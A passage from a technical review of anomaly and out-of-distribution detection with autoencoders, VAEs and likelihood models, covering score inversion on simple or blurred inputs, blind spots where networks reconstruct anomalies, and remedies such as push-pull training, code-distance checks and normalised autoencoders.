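|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 27.59 | | 63.04 | |
| Blur 0.2 | 29.11 | 0.355 | 62.06 | 0.727 |
| Blur 0.4 | 30.84 | 0.217 | 62.41 | 0.658 |
| Blur 0.6 | 32.85 | 0.111 | 62.37 | 0.673 |
| Blur 0.8 | 35.22 | 0.053 | 61.95 | 0.770 |
| Blur 1.0 | 37.01 | 0.035 | 62.72 | 0.572 |

The VAE's PSNR rises by 9.42 dB between the clean frames and the most strongly blurred ones, meaning its mean squared error is almost nine times smaller. On the usual brightness scale from 0 to 255, the typical error shrinks from about 10.6 levels to 3.6. The AUROC falls at every step, so the VAE's error scores make frames look more familiar as the blur increases. Including two further tests on another set of motion-blurred images, the VAE's AUROC averages 0.133 over seven blur settings.

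The plain autoencoder copies nearly everything, with a PSNR of 63 dB, which corresponds to a typical error of less than a fifth of one brightness level. The strongest blur changes the PSNR by only 0.32 dB. The AUROC averages 0.568 over the seven settings but ranges from 0.162 to 0.770. The lowest value comes from comparing blurred images with sharp photographs of other scenes, which came from a dataset with more fine detail per pixel.

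This comparison doesn't isolate the cause of the VAE's inversion. The preprint attributes it to the penalty on the VAE's code, which reduces fidelity on clean images and can favour low frequencies. But the codes also differ in length: the plain autoencoder's has 3/4 as many numbers as the image, and the VAE's has 1/48 as many. In the eight-mode example, a short code is enough to cause inversion in the linear autoencoder, which has no penalty. The VAE is also a ready-made component of the image generator Stable Diffusion and wasn't trained on the clean images that served as ID data for the plain autoencoder, so the experiment tests a general-purpose image compressor rather than a detector built for these frames.

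Reversing the rule and flagging low errors would catch the blur but miss other kinds of damage. In a test on the same photographs with and without added noise, the noise lowered the VAE's PSNR from 26.49 to 18.86 dB, and the AUROC was 0.998. The AUROC averaged 0.791 on rain, which adds fine streaks, and 0.449 on underwater photographs. The rain and underwater tests used clean photographs of other scenes for comparison, so differences in content could account for part of these results.

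### Why the error gap can be negative

Javid, Shoushtari and González-Prelcic (2026), in *DUO*, a preprint on OOD detection, derive an exact expression for the gap between OOD and ID error. Their result concerns denoisers, which, like a denoising autoencoder, estimate a clean image x from a noisy version y. If p is the distribution of ID images, the denoiser with the lowest mean squared error on them returns the average of all the clean ID images that could have produced y, weighted by their probability:

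D_p(y) = E_p[x | y]

Let q be the distribution of OOD images, and D_q the best denoiser for those. The detector never has access to D_q, but it is useful for the analysis. On OOD images, the error of the ID denoiser splits into two parts:

E_q‖x − D_p(y)‖² = E_q‖x − D_q(y)‖² + E_q‖D_q(y) − D_p(y)‖²

There is no cross term because, for any given y, the errors of D_q average to zero. The first part is the error that would remain even with a denoiser made for OOD images, so it measures how hard they are to denoise. The second measures how far the ID denoiser departs from that ideal. Subtracting the ID error from both sides gives

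OOD error − ID error = (OOD difficulty − ID difficulty) + mismatch

where each difficulty is the error of the best denoiser for that distribution. The mismatch is a squared distance, so it cannot be negative. But the difference in difficulty can be, and if it is negative enough, it outweighs the mismatch and inverts the score.

We can check this with a single Gaussian variable. Suppose ID and OOD values both have mean 0, with variances of 3 and 0.5 respectively, and the noise has variance 1. The best denoiser for a zero-mean Gaussian of variance v multiplies the noisy value y by v/(v + 1), and its expected squared error is also v/(v + 1).

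- The ID denoiser multiplies by 3/4, and its error on ID values is 0.75.
- The best OOD denoiser would multiply by 1/3, and its error on OOD values would be 0.333.
- The ID denoiser's error on OOD values is (1/4)² × 0.5 + (3/4)² × 1 = 0.594, where the first term comes from shrinking the value and the second from the noise that remains.

The gap is 0.594 − 0.75 = −0.156, which is the sum of two parts. The difference in difficulty is 0.333 − 0.75 = −0.417. The mismatch is the squared difference between the two multipliers times the variance of y, or (3/4 − 1/3)² × 1.5 = 0.260. If the detector averages each input's error over many draws of the noise, its AUROC is about 0.25.

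Moving the OOD values far enough from the ID mean makes OOD inputs harder to reconstruct than ID inputs again. An offset of m adds m²/16 to the mismatch and leaves the difficulty unchanged, so the gap becomes positive once m exceeds about 1.58. The inversion therefore affects OOD data that lie near the ID mean and vary less than the ID data.

Better training cannot remove this inversion, because the denoiser in the example is already optimal for ID data. More training data, a larger network or more training steps can only bring a real network closer to D_p, and so closer to a gap of −0.156. A worse denoiser might rank the inputs correctly by accident, but changing the order reliably requires a different training objective or score.

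The error of a linear autoencoder with a short code splits in a similar way. On OOD data, it equals the error of the best projection for those data plus an excess that cannot be negative. In the eight-mode example, blurring leaves frequencies 1, 2 and 3 as the strongest modes, so the ID projection is also the best one for blurred images and the excess is zero. The gap of about −0.125 therefore comes entirely from the difference in difficulty.

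Javid and colleagues measured both parts for the two most strongly inverted pairs in their benchmark, which had CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100 as ID data and SVHN house numbers as OOD data. They trained a separate denoiser on house numbers to estimate how hard those images are to denoise. The house numbers were easier than the CIFAR images, and the mismatch offset only 18% to 51% of that advantage, depending on the pair and the noise level. The estimated parts added up to the observed gap to within 8.3%, and to within 1.3% at low noise levels. This agreement matters because trained denoisers only approximate the ideal ones in the derivation.

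The amount of noise also affects whether ID or OOD inputs have the higher error. Suppose ID values are always −1 or 1, with equal probability, and OOD values are always 0. If the noise has a standard deviation of 3, the noisy input contains little information about the original ID value, so the denoiser returns something near 0. The expected error is about 0.09 on OOD values and 0.90 on ID values, so the score is inverted. If the standard deviation is 0.3, the denoiser usually returns a value close to −1 or 1. The expected error is then about 0.77 on OOD values and 0.001 on ID values, and the score is nearly perfect. Javid and colleagues prove the same reversal for ID data on two parallel sheets with OOD data midway between them. The inversion resembles the failure between the arms of Alain and Bengio's spiral, except that their formula assumes very little noise.

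### The same problem in likelihoods

Score inversion also occurs in models that don't use reconstruction error. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) found it in models that estimate how probable an image is. They trained Glow, a flow model, on CIFAR-10 and measured its likelihoods in bits per dimension, the average number of bits the model would need to store each value in the image. Fewer bits mean a higher likelihood. New CIFAR-10 images needed 3.464 bits per dimension and images of house numbers needed 2.389, a difference of about 3,300 bits over the 3,072 values in an image.

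A Glow model trained on Fashion-MNIST also gave unfamiliar images a higher likelihood, with 1.833 bits for handwritten digits and 2.958 for new clothing images. Nalisnick and colleagues saw the same pattern in VAEs and in PixelCNN. It was present throughout Glow's training, so stopping early would not have prevented it. A model trained on house numbers did not give CIFAR-10 photographs a higher likelihood, so the high likelihood of house numbers under the CIFAR-10 model was evidently not due to their being unfamiliar.

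For a restricted kind of flow model, Nalisnick and colleagues trace the difference to the means and variances of the two datasets and the model's curvature. Even the exact ID density can rank inputs wrongly, as in the three-number example. In the Gaussian example, OOD values take 0.60 fewer bits to encode on average than ID values.

Thousands of values near the centre are suspicious together, even though any one of them would be ordinary. If an image consisted of 3,072 independent Gaussian values with variance 3, the average of their squares would almost always lie between 2.7 and 3.3. An image with an average of 0.5 would be extremely unusual, even though the model gives it a higher density. A detector could therefore flag likelihoods that are too high as well as too low. Nalisnick's group later proposed such a test, called a typicality test, for batches of inputs. In Javid and colleagues'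 comparison, a typicality test with CIFAR-10 as ID data had an AUROC of 0.714 on house numbers but only 0.469 on faces. Real photographs vary far more in complexity than independent Gaussian values would, so a simple image is harder to recognise as abnormal.

Havtorn, Frellsen and colleagues (2021), in *Hierarchical VAEs Know What They Don't Know*, offer an explanation based on what different datasets have in common. A hierarchical VAE has a stack of codes. The lowest is closest to the pixels and holds the most numbers, while the higher ones are smaller and more abstract. Havtorn and colleagues trained one such network on images of clothing and another on handwritten digits, then compared the features each extracted from the same images. Features from early layers were strongly correlated between the two networks, but those from later layers were less so. The clothing network also reconstructed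 digits about as well as clothing.

Havtorn and colleagues conclude that the lowest codes represent generic features, such as edges, that can describe many kinds of image. These features are "low-level" because they are close to the pixels, but they are not low-frequency, since edges contain a lot of fine detail. To test the idea, the researchers replaced an image's lowest codes with random ones that were plausible under the model given the higher codes. The reconstructed digits looked more like clothing. In a network trained on faces, sunglasses first turned into ordinary glasses and then disappeared.

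In Javid and colleagues' decomposition, the mismatch is small if the features a network learns from ID data also suit OOD data. A small mismatch alone would make OOD errors about equal to ID errors. For OOD errors to be lower, the OOD inputs must also be simpler and therefore easier to reconstruct, as digits on a plain black background are compared with textured clothing.

The score that Havtorn and colleagues propose compares two estimates of the log-likelihood of an image. One uses all of the image's own codes, and the other replaces the lowest k codes as in the experiment above:

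LLR(x) = L(x) − L^{>k}(x)

A large difference means that the image needed its own low-level codes, which the higher-level codes could not predict. This suggests an unfamiliar object. Both estimates contain the image's true log-likelihood under the model, so subtracting one from the other cancels it and removes the direct advantage it gives simple images. But the score is designed to detect unfamiliar content, and its derivation does not guarantee that it would flag a blurred photograph of a familiar object.

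### Subtracting the compressed length

A more direct correction estimates how simple an image is and adjusts the score accordingly. *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models* (Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues, 2019) uses the size of the compressed image file as the estimate. According to *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021), the supporting experiment started from random noise and repeatedly averaged neighbouring pixels, enlarging the result to its original size each time. This made the images simpler without making them more like the training data, and the simpler images tended to have higher likelihoods.

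FRL later adopted this correction, which subtracts the number of bits a standard compressor uses for an image from the number the model uses. The compressor is not fitted to the ID data, so the trained model should save the most bits relative to it on ID images. Suppose a familiar photograph takes 3.5 bits per value with the model and 6 with the compressor, while an unfamiliar image of a house number takes 2.4 and 4. The scores are −2.5 and −1.6, so the house number now correctly ranks as more unfamiliar.

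The correction can also overshoot. An unfamiliar scene full of detail might take 3.9 bits with the model and 7 with the compressor, which gives −3.1, lower than the familiar photograph. In Cai and Li's results with GLOW, for example, the correction ranked images of house numbers correctly against familiar images but reversed the ranking for LSUN scenes. One likely reason is that a model trained on any photographs learns to predict neighbouring pixels better than a general compressor does, so it saves more bits on more detailed images, even if the subject is unfamiliar.

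Cai and Li found a milder version of this trade-off with PixelCNN++. The AUROC rose from 0.129 to 0.737 on house numbers and from 0.000 to 0.967 on handwritten digits, but fell from 0.852 to 0.640 on LSUN. They say the correction failed on pure noise with the VAE because compressed length only approximates complexity.

Havtorn and colleagues object that no single compressor is best for every kind of OOD data, and that choosing one builds prior knowledge about the data into the detector. Javid and colleagues applied the correction to likelihoods from diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise in many steps. Over twelve pairs of datasets, the average AUROC was 0.584 without the correction and 0.576 with it. No pair's AUROC changed by more than 0.02, so the correction barely altered the ranking of images. With CIFAR-10 as ID data and house numbers as OOD data, the uncorrected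 AUROC was 0.545, so there was no strong inversion to correct.

A plain autoencoder's squared error and an image's file size have different units, so there is no natural way to subtract the file size from the error. A builder could use held-out ID images to estimate the normal error for each file size, then score a new image by how far its error exceeds that level. But the estimate is only reliable for file sizes that occur among the ID images. If the blur in the eight-mode example reduces error and complexity together, this correction can at most make blurred images look normal.

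### Likelihood regret

Xiao, Yan and Amit (2020), in *Likelihood Regret*, report that many of the earlier corrections fail when applied to VAEs. Their alternative asks how much better the VAE could describe an input if its encoder had specialised in that one input:

1. Encode the input x with the trained encoder and calculate the usual estimate of its log-likelihood.
2. Keep the decoder fixed and adjust the encoder to make this estimate as high as possible for x alone.
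3. Use the improvement as the score, and flag x as OOD if it is large.

An encoder trained on ID images should already be close to the best setting for a familiar input, so adjusting it for that input should help little. For an unfamiliar input, the trained encoder may choose a poor code, and adjusting it can help a lot. A simple image has a high likelihood estimate both before and after the adjustment, so comparing the two estimates largely cancels the effect of its simplicity. Both estimates come from the VAE, so no external compressor is necessary.

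Likelihood regret depends on the encoder making mistakes on OOD inputs, but it may not make them. In the extreme case of a linear VAE trained to its optimum, the encoder gives the ideal distribution over codes for any input, familiar or not. Adjusting the encoder then improves nothing, so likelihood regret is zero for every image. A deep encoder is generally not ideal for every input, but regret will still be small for an unfamiliar image if the features learned from ID data happen to suit it.

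The adjustment also takes time, because it requires a separate optimisation for every test input. Havtorn and colleagues warn that this takes a lot of computation for large hierarchical VAEs and for large numbers of inputs. In Cai and Li's tests on CIFAR-10, the two methods detected OOD images about equally well, but the best version of likelihood regret processed 2.6 images per second, compared with 169.3 for FRL, which needs no optimisation at test time. On larger images of faces, Cai and Li report an AUROC 10.7% lower for likelihood regret than for FRL. They could not apply likelihood regret to GLOW or PixelCNN++, which have no separate encoder to adjust.

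## When the autoencoder copies anomalies

Blurred and simple images can have low reconstruction error because they contain little detail for the network to lose. Other anomalies have low error because the network reproduces their unfamiliar features accurately, which can happen even when the bottleneck has only one or two dimensions.

### Perfect reconstruction far from the data

A linear autoencoder can perfectly reconstruct a distant input such as (3000, 0, 0) in the three-number example. Bouman and Heskes prove that such inputs can be as far from the training data as one likes. Let V be the matrix whose d columns are the top principal components. The columns have length 1 and are at right angles to one another, so VᵀV is the identity matrix, and the network reconstructs x as VVᵀx. In slightly simplified form, the proof has four steps:

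1. Pick any code c and let a = Vc. The reconstruction of a is VVᵀVc = Vc = a, so the error is zero.
2. Project every training input onto the retained directions. Choose one of these directions, v, and find the projection that lies farthest along it.
3. Start from that projection and move a further distance δ along v. The new point is still a combination of the columns of V, so by step 1 its error is also zero.
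4. Measured along v alone, every training input is at least δ behind the new point. The full distance between them is therefore at least δ too.

The argument holds however large δ is. Adding offset terms to the network does not help. The best offsets only subtract the training mean from the input and add it back to the output, so the same argument applies to the centred data.

However, the inputs may be bounded. If pixel values lie between 0 and 1, the Euclidean distance between two 784-pixel images is at most 28. Sensor readings and packet counts can take much larger values.

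Most deep networks are nonlinear because they contain ReLU units, which output zero when their input is negative and pass it on unchanged when it is positive. This does not stop them from copying distant inputs. Suppose the training data are points (α, α) on a diagonal line, with α between −3 and 3, and the network has a single hidden unit:

h = max(0, (x₁ + x₂)/2 + 5), x̂ = (h − 5, h − 5)

The autoencoder reconstructs all the training data perfectly. It also reconstructs (1000, 1000) perfectly, but it maps (4, −4), which is much closer to the data, to (0, 0). For (−1000, −1000), the unit switches off and the autoencoder returns (−5, −5), which gives an enormous error.

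Bouman and Heskes use the same kind of diagonal data as their simplest nonlinear case. They argue that larger ReLU networks behave similarly because, beyond the edge of the data, units eventually stop switching on or off. After that, the network is a fixed linear function plus an offset. The error never grows in a direction where the network reproduces all of each further step. Even if it reproduces only 99%, moving the input by 10 adds only 0.1 to the length of the residual, so the error can stay low over a long distance.

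In tests on two-dimensional data with small autoencoders that had a one-number code, a ReLU network trained on a single Gaussian cluster reconstructed some points well outside the data almost perfectly. Its error at those points was lower than in much of the area where the training points lay. Training on data scattered around a parabola produced larger areas of low error outside the data.

Sigmoid units output values between 0 and 1, so a decoder built from them can produce only a limited range of outputs, and the error has to grow when the input moves far enough away. In Bouman and Heskes's single-cluster test, accurate reconstruction stopped near the ends of the cluster. But when they trained a sigmoid network on two clusters, points in a band between the clusters had lower errors than many training points. Deep sigmoid networks are also hard to train, because the signal that adjusts the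 weights shrinks as it passes back through the layers.

When the code is a single number, a failure between clusters is difficult to avoid. Suppose two clusters have codes of −1 and 1, and that decoding a code near either one and encoding the result gives a code closer to that cluster's. A code of −0.9 then moves down and a code of 0.9 moves up. Since the network is continuous, at least one code in between stays where it is. The network exactly reproduces the decoder's output for this code, even if nothing like it occurred in training. Alain and Bengio's formula similarly predicts almost no error midway between two Gaussians.

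### A non-digit with a lower error than any training image

Bouman and Heskes also tested a convolutional autoencoder on MNIST, using the digits 4, 5 and 7 as ID data. It had ReLU units, a final sigmoid layer to keep pixel values between 0 and 1, and a code of two numbers. Because the code was so short, they could search it directly by decoding points on a grid, passing each image back through the autoencoder, and measuring the reconstruction error.

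One of these images had an error of 0.014, while the lowest error on any training image was 8.47, about 600 times as high. The image shares some features with the training digits but is not recognisably a 4, a 5 or a 7. (An average over pixels between 0 and 1 could not exceed 1, so the figures are probably sums over all 784 pixels.)

The ratio exaggerates the practical danger. The constructed image came from the decoder, so the network can reproduce it exactly if the encoder finds the right code. Real handwriting varies in far more than two ways, so a two-number code leaves some error on every real digit. The test proves that strange images with very low errors exist, but it does not measure how often they would occur in practice.

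A second network, trained on 0s and 1s, had a low-error area where the codes of the two classes met. An image from this area mixed features of both digits and had an error of 0.022, while the lowest error for any training image was 1.61. Another low-error area, at the edge of the 1s, contained few training codes but decoded to a diagonal 1. Such a 1 is uncommon but acceptable, so low error away from most of the training data is sometimes what the user wants.

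Bouman and Heskes report that whether the fault appeared depended on the random seed and on which digits they chose as ID data. In some runs, the low-error areas disappeared after one epoch and returned after the next. Finding no fault in one trained network is therefore weak evidence that another with the same design, or even the same network after more training, is free of it. Bouman and Heskes recommend searching each trained network for anomalies with low reconstruction error before relying on it. Because a grid search is impractical for longer codes, they suggest numerical optimisation instead, but they did not test this.

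### Keeping the classes without their combinations

The preprint *When Does Unsupervised Learning Succeed or Fail?*, by Yamaç, Mustu and colleagues, relates these failures to the set of outputs a network can produce, which they call its learned range. An ideal network replaces each input with the nearest point in this range, so the error depends only on the distance to that point.

Suppose each input has four numbers and there are two normal classes. Inputs in class A have the form (s, u, 0, 0), and inputs in class B have the form (s, 0, u, 0). The table gives the squared distance from four inputs to three possible ranges.

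| Input | Range covers all combinations of A and B | Range covers only A and B | Range covers only what A and B share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class A, (1, 2, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Class B, (1, 0, 3, 0) | 0 | 0 | 9 |
| Anomaly mixing A and B, (1, 2, 2, 0) | 0 | 4 | 8 |
| Anomaly with a new feature, (1, 0, 0, 2) | 4 | 4 | 4 |

The widest range misses the anomaly that mixes the two classes, a failure that Yamaç and colleagues call join blindness. The narrowest range raises false alarms because it gives the class B input a higher error than either anomaly. Yamaç and colleagues call the tendency to keep shared features at the expense of class-specific ones meet preference. Only the middle range separates both anomalies from both normal inputs.

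A linear autoencoder cannot learn the middle range, because if it can output (0, 2, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 2, 0), it can also output their sum, (0, 2, 2, 0), which belongs to neither class. With a code of three numbers, it learns the widest range.

With a shorter code, the autoencoder may lose the features that distinguish the classes. Suppose there are two equally common classes, and the shared coordinate has a variance of 1. Each class-specific coordinate has a variance of 1.5 within its own class and is zero in the other, so its variance over the whole dataset is only 0.75. A linear autoencoder with a one-number code therefore keeps the shared coordinate. With ten equally common classes, the variance of each class-specific coordinate would fall to 0.15, so the shared coordinate's advantage in variance grows with the number of classes.

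Yamaç and colleagues compared three small autoencoders on toy data with two normal groups. Linear networks with a two-number code and a one-number code had AUROCs of 0.456 and 0.422, respectively. A ReLU network with a two-number code reached 1.000, and its average error on anomalies was 6.6 times its error on normal test data. A nonlinear network can therefore learn the right range, but Bouman and Heskes's ReLU networks show that the ordinary training loss does not require it to.

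The geometry is also idealized. A real autoencoder may not return the nearest point in its range, and when it doesn't, its error is larger than the distance in the table. The middle range gives the largest average gap among all ranges that contain the normal data, but a large average gap does not guarantee a high AUROC.

### Push-pull training

To discourage the unwanted combinations, Yamaç and colleagues train the network on artificially damaged ID inputs. Let s be a clean input, s̃ its damaged version, and ŝ the network's reconstruction of s̃. With d for distance, the extra loss is

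d(ŝ, s) + max(0, α d(s̃, s) − d(ŝ, s̃))

The first term pulls the reconstruction towards the clean input, and the second pushes it away from the damaged input until the distance between them reaches α times the size of the damage. Training also keeps the usual reconstruction loss on clean inputs, so the network cannot meet the new requirement by reconstructing everything badly.

Suppose the damage moves an input by a distance of 10, and α is 1. A network that copies the damage has an extra loss of 10 + 10 = 20, while one that restores the clean input has an extra loss of 0. If α is 0, the second term disappears and the method becomes a denoising autoencoder.

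If α is 2, restoring the clean input leaves a loss of 10. Moving the reconstruction past the clean input, directly away from the damaged one, increases the pull term and reduces the push term by the same amount. The extra loss therefore doesn't penalise a moderate overshoot. Even so, α values of 2 or 3 tended to work best in the benchmark experiments.

The full method adds a second autoencoder, which takes the first one's codes as input. Training freezes the first autoencoder and applies push-pull to the second, to remove combinations that the first one kept. At test time, the first autoencoder's decoder turns the second one's output back into an image, which the detector compares with the input image.

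Yamaç and colleagues tested each part on Bouman and Heskes's MNIST task, with the digits 4, 5 and 7 as in-distribution data and the other seven as anomalies. The anomalies were real handwritten digits rather than constructed images.

| Network | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Reproduced baseline, code of 2 numbers | 0.866 |
| Code of 9 numbers | 0.893 |
| Code of 9, denoising | 0.895 |
| Code of 9, push-pull | 0.897 |
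| Push-pull with a second autoencoder | 0.909 |
| Same, with a sparsity penalty | 0.928 |
| Same, with a sparsity penalty and masking | 0.929 |

The longer code accounts for 0.027 of the total gain of 0.063. Push-pull alone adds only 0.004, which is no larger than the variation between random seeds, and denoising can also provide 0.002 of that. The second autoencoder helps only when combined with push-pull. When Yamaç and colleagues trained it with the ordinary loss, the AUROC stayed at 0.893 because the second network could copy the codes.

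The best combination also depends on the ID digits. With 1, 3 and 7 as anomalies and the other seven digits as ID data, push-pull raised the AUROC from 0.704 to 0.722, and the second autoencoder raised it to 0.816. Adding the sparsity penalty then lowered it to 0.782. With 1, 2, 5, 7 and 8 as ID data, the second autoencoder made almost no difference.

The second autoencoder catches many 1s that the image error misses. With 4, 5 and 7 as ID data, Yamaç and colleagues set thresholds on the image error and on the second network's code error that together gave about 5% false alarms. The image error flagged 87.6% of the 8s but only 12.3% of the 1s. The code error flagged 57.6% of the 1s, and the second network often turned them into something like a 7. This fits the geometry if a 1 is close to a combination of strokes from the normal digits. The two errors together missed 87% of the 9s.

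The method also helped with photographs. In the image-degradation tests where the plain autoencoder copied nearly everything, push-pull raised the average AUROC over 16 settings from 0.504 to 0.929, and the second autoencoder raised it to 0.941. The detector also caught rain and underwater conditions well, although the artificial damage used in training included blur and noise but neither of these. For the mildest motion blur, however, push-pull lowered the AUROC from 0.727 to 0.608.

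The gains were smaller on CIFAR-10, with one class at a time as ID data. The AUROC was 0.690 for the plain autoencoder, 0.713 with push-pull and 0.717 with the second autoencoder. Yamaç and colleagues chose the checkpoint for each run using validation data that contained anomalies, so a builder without such data would probably get lower figures.

The main drawback of push-pull is that the builder has to choose the artificial damage. Yamaç and colleagues note that their guarantee covers only the neighbourhoods that this damage reaches. An anomaly very different from the damage may still lie within the network's range. The second autoencoder also needs separate training and, in the photograph experiments, doubles the number of weights.

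### Checking the code as well as the error

A simpler remedy keeps the network unchanged and checks whether an input's code is unusual. Denouden, Salay and colleagues (2018), in the preprint *Improving Reconstruction Autoencoder Out-of-Distribution Detection with Mahalanobis Distance*, combine reconstruction error with the Mahalanobis distance between the input's code and those of ID data. The detector needs only the mean and covariance of the ID codes, plus a weight for each part of the score.

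In the linear case, the two parts complement each other exactly. Take ID data with variances 9, 4 and 1, and a code that keeps the first two coordinates. The input (3000, 0, 0) has no reconstruction error, but its code is 1,000 standard deviations from the mean. The squared code distance plus the squared error is

x₁²/9 + x₂²/4 + x₃²

This is the squared Mahalanobis distance of the full input. If the ID data are Gaussian, ranking inputs by this score is the same as ranking them by density, so the combined detector has none of the distant blind spots in Bouman and Heskes's proof.

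The distance is less useful when ID codes form separate clusters. Suppose each code is a single number, with half of the ID codes centred on −3 and half on 3, and a variance of 1 within each cluster. The overall mean is 0 and the overall variance is 10. A code of 0 lies in the gap between the clusters but has a distance of 0, while a code at the centre of either cluster has a distance of about 0.95. The detector therefore assigns a lower anomaly score to the code in the gap than to codes at the cluster centres.

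A density model with several clusters can represent the gap. One example is DAGMM, which Zong and colleagues introduced in 2018. It fits a mixture of Gaussians to the codes together with measures of reconstruction error. But DAGMM can't separate an anomaly from ID data if both have the same code and similar reconstruction errors. In a test by Yoon and colleagues that held out one MNIST digit at a time, DAGMM's average AUROC was 0.423, below chance. Bouman and Heskes also conclude from their experiments that distances and densities in the code space do not always work for detecting anomalies.

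### Rebuilding inputs from stored codes

In *Memorizing Normality to Detect Anomaly*, Gong, Liu and colleagues (2019) restrict what the decoder receives. Their network, MemAE, learns a list of codes from the ID data. For each new input, it compares the encoder's output with this list and passes the decoder a weighted average of the most similar codes. The decoder therefore has to reconstruct even an anomaly from codes learned on ID data.

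The weights are positive and sum to 1, so the average can't lie outside the region spanned by the stored codes. If every stored value is between −10 and 10, an input with a code of 3,000 reaches the decoder with a value of at most 10. This prevents the network from copying inputs ever farther from the data. Mixtures are still possible, because half of a stored 4 plus half of a stored 7 is a valid average. MemAE reduces this risk by setting small weights to zero, so that each reconstruction draws on only a few entries.

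ID inputs must pass through the same list, which makes their reconstructions less accurate. Yoon and colleagues warn that errors on unfamiliar examples of normal data can be large because the memory limits generalisation. Bouman and Heskes call the loss of reconstruction quality severe and add that the module makes the network considerably more complex to train. The code distance avoids both problems because it changes only the score.

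### Raising the error where the data are absent

To build their normalised autoencoder, Yoon and colleagues convert the reconstruction error E(x) into a probability density,

p(x) = exp(−E(x)/T) / Ω

where T is a positive constant and Ω makes the density total one over all possible inputs. Training maximises the density of the ID data.

The effect is easiest to see when there are only two possible inputs, A and B, the training data contain only A, and T is 1. If the network reproduces both exactly, each has a probability of 1/2, and the loss, −log p(A), is 0.69. Raising the error on B to 5 reduces the loss to 0.007. A plain autoencoder's loss would be zero in both cases.

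There are too many possible images to calculate Ω directly. Instead, each training step draws sample images from the model's current distribution, then lowers the error on training images and raises it on the samples. An unfamiliar image with a low error has a high density under the model, so it should eventually appear among the samples.

The sampling procedure starts from some image and moves in many small steps towards lower error, with random noise added at each step. If it starts from training images and takes few steps, it may never reach a low-error area far from them. Yoon and colleagues start it from images that the decoder can produce, because any image with a low error must be close to one of these.

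Their MNIST test shows how much this choice matters. They trained each model on nine digits and used the tenth as OOD data. The table gives the AUROC for the four digits hardest for a plain autoencoder, and the average over all ten.

| Model | 1 | 4 | 7 | 9 | Average of ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain autoencoder | 0.131 | 0.661 | 0.542 | 0.537 | 0.677 |
| Denoising autoencoder | 0.124 | 0.884 | 0.533 | 0.625 | 0.731 |
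| VAE, reconstruction error | 0.391 | 0.860 | 0.774 | 0.721 | 0.839 |
| Normalised, samples started from training images | 0.098 | 0.656 | 0.537 | 0.500 | 0.679 |
| Normalised, samples started from decoder outputs | 0.919 | 0.949 | 0.975 | 0.934 | 0.955 |

Yoon and colleagues suggest that these four digits are hard because a network can build them from parts of other digits. A 4 laid over a 7, for example, looks like a 9. This is the same kind of mixture as in Yamaç and colleagues' geometry. With the better starting points, the normalised autoencoder largely stops reproducing such mixtures, although it has the same structure as the plain autoencoder.

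It also corrects some strong score inversions. With CIFAR-10 as ID data, the AUROC rose from 0.175 to 0.920 on house numbers and from 0.006 to 0.963 on uniform grey images. The decoder can usually produce simple images, so the samples include them and training raises their error. Yoon and colleagues used a separate OOD dataset to help choose the settings, so the method as tested relied partly on OOD examples.

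This method makes training slower and more delicate. Every step requires running the sampling procedure, and on image data Yoon and colleagues had to train the network as an ordinary autoencoder first to get decent results. They also added a penalty to keep the errors on the samples from growing without limit.

*Wasserstein normalized autoencoder for anomaly detection* (CMS Collaboration, 2025) examines this instability in particle physics. The CMS Collaboration, which runs one of the large detectors at CERN, wanted to find unusual jets (sprays of particles from a collision). The ID data were simulated jets, each described by eight numbers, from events that produce top quarks. A plain autoencoder could barely distinguish them from the simulated anomalies, with AUROCs close to 0.5. Shortening the code from six numbers to as few as two did not help.

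The normalised autoencoder failed in two ways. Its loss is the average error on the training data minus the average error on the samples. Once the first term was small, training could keep lowering the loss by increasing the second, until both errors grew out of control. The CMS Collaboration changed the loss so that it was smallest when the two averages were equal. Training was then more stable, but after about 4,000 epochs the AUROC started to fall while the difference between the averages stayed near zero.

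Equal average errors can hide a low-error area that contains no training data. Suppose the training values are 0 and 1, the samples are 0 and 5, and all have an error of 0.2. The average errors match, although the network also reproduces 5. The Wasserstein distance, which is the average distance one set of values has to move to become the other, shows the difference because it is (0 + 4)/2 = 2.

The CMS Collaboration found that this distance, which is calculated without anomalies, rose when detection began to deteriorate. They then used it as the training loss. In their tests, the distance was lowest when discrimination was best, so the builder can decide when to stop training using only ID data. The new version detected anomalies at least as well as the earlier normalised models, and it worked just as well when every hidden layer was wider than the input.

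Calculating the distance takes about 90% of the training time for each batch, and training can be up to ten times slower than for the earlier normalised autoencoder. At test time, the network needs no more computation than a plain autoencoder. But each jet is described by only eight numbers, while a photograph has thousands of pixels. In so many dimensions, a batch of a few thousand samples covers very little of the space, so the distance is much harder to estimate accurately.

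### Deliberate evasion

A rare blind spot may barely affect the AUROC, but it matters more if someone is looking for it, because an attacker needs only one input that works to get malicious traffic past an alarm. Bouman and Heskes warn that attackers could exploit the areas where an autoencoder reproduces inputs far from the training data.

A small change to an anomaly may also let it escape detection by bringing its residual below the alarm threshold. In a linear autoencoder, the length of the residual changes by at most the distance the input moves. If an anomaly has a residual of length 5 and the threshold is 3, escaping detection requires a change of at least 2. A nonlinear network may amplify the change. If its reconstruction can move up to nine times as far as the input, the residual can move up to ten times as far, and the guaranteed minimum change falls to 0.2.

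Training can limit this sensitivity. In *ARAE*, Salehi, Arya and colleagues (2021) train the encoder to give ID images nearly the same codes after small changes chosen to be as disruptive as possible. Bouman and Heskes doubt that this makes the detector reliable, because anomalies can also have codes close to those of ID data. Even a network that is very stable around every ID image can reproduce an anomaly far from those images.

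Normalised autoencoders address distant anomalies more directly, because training involves finding unfamiliar inputs with low reconstruction errors and raising those errors. This only protects against the kinds of anomalies that the search finds. Checking the latent code as well as the error also makes it harder for anomalies to go undetected, since they must then fall within the normal range on both.

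Showing that any of these defences withstands an opponent requires a test in which the opponent knows about the defence and adapts to it. High AUROCs on a fixed set of anomalies are not enough. The test should also allow only changes that the opponent could make in practice. For example, an intruder's packets must still reach their target and carry out the attack, so a detector may be safer than a test with unrestricted changes would suggest.

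## Replacing the autoencoder with diffusion models, masking or classifier features

A plain autoencoder's bottleneck is fixed after training, and its score compares pixels. Detectors that use diffusion models or masking corrupt the input and have a network restore it, so developers can adjust the amount of corruption without retraining. Detectors built around a classifier compare features instead of pixels, so an image's content affects the score more than its fine texture does.

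### Noise as a bottleneck

A diffusion model is a network that learns to remove noise from images. Training mixes an image x with Gaussian noise ε, which has variance 1 in every pixel:

y = αx + βε

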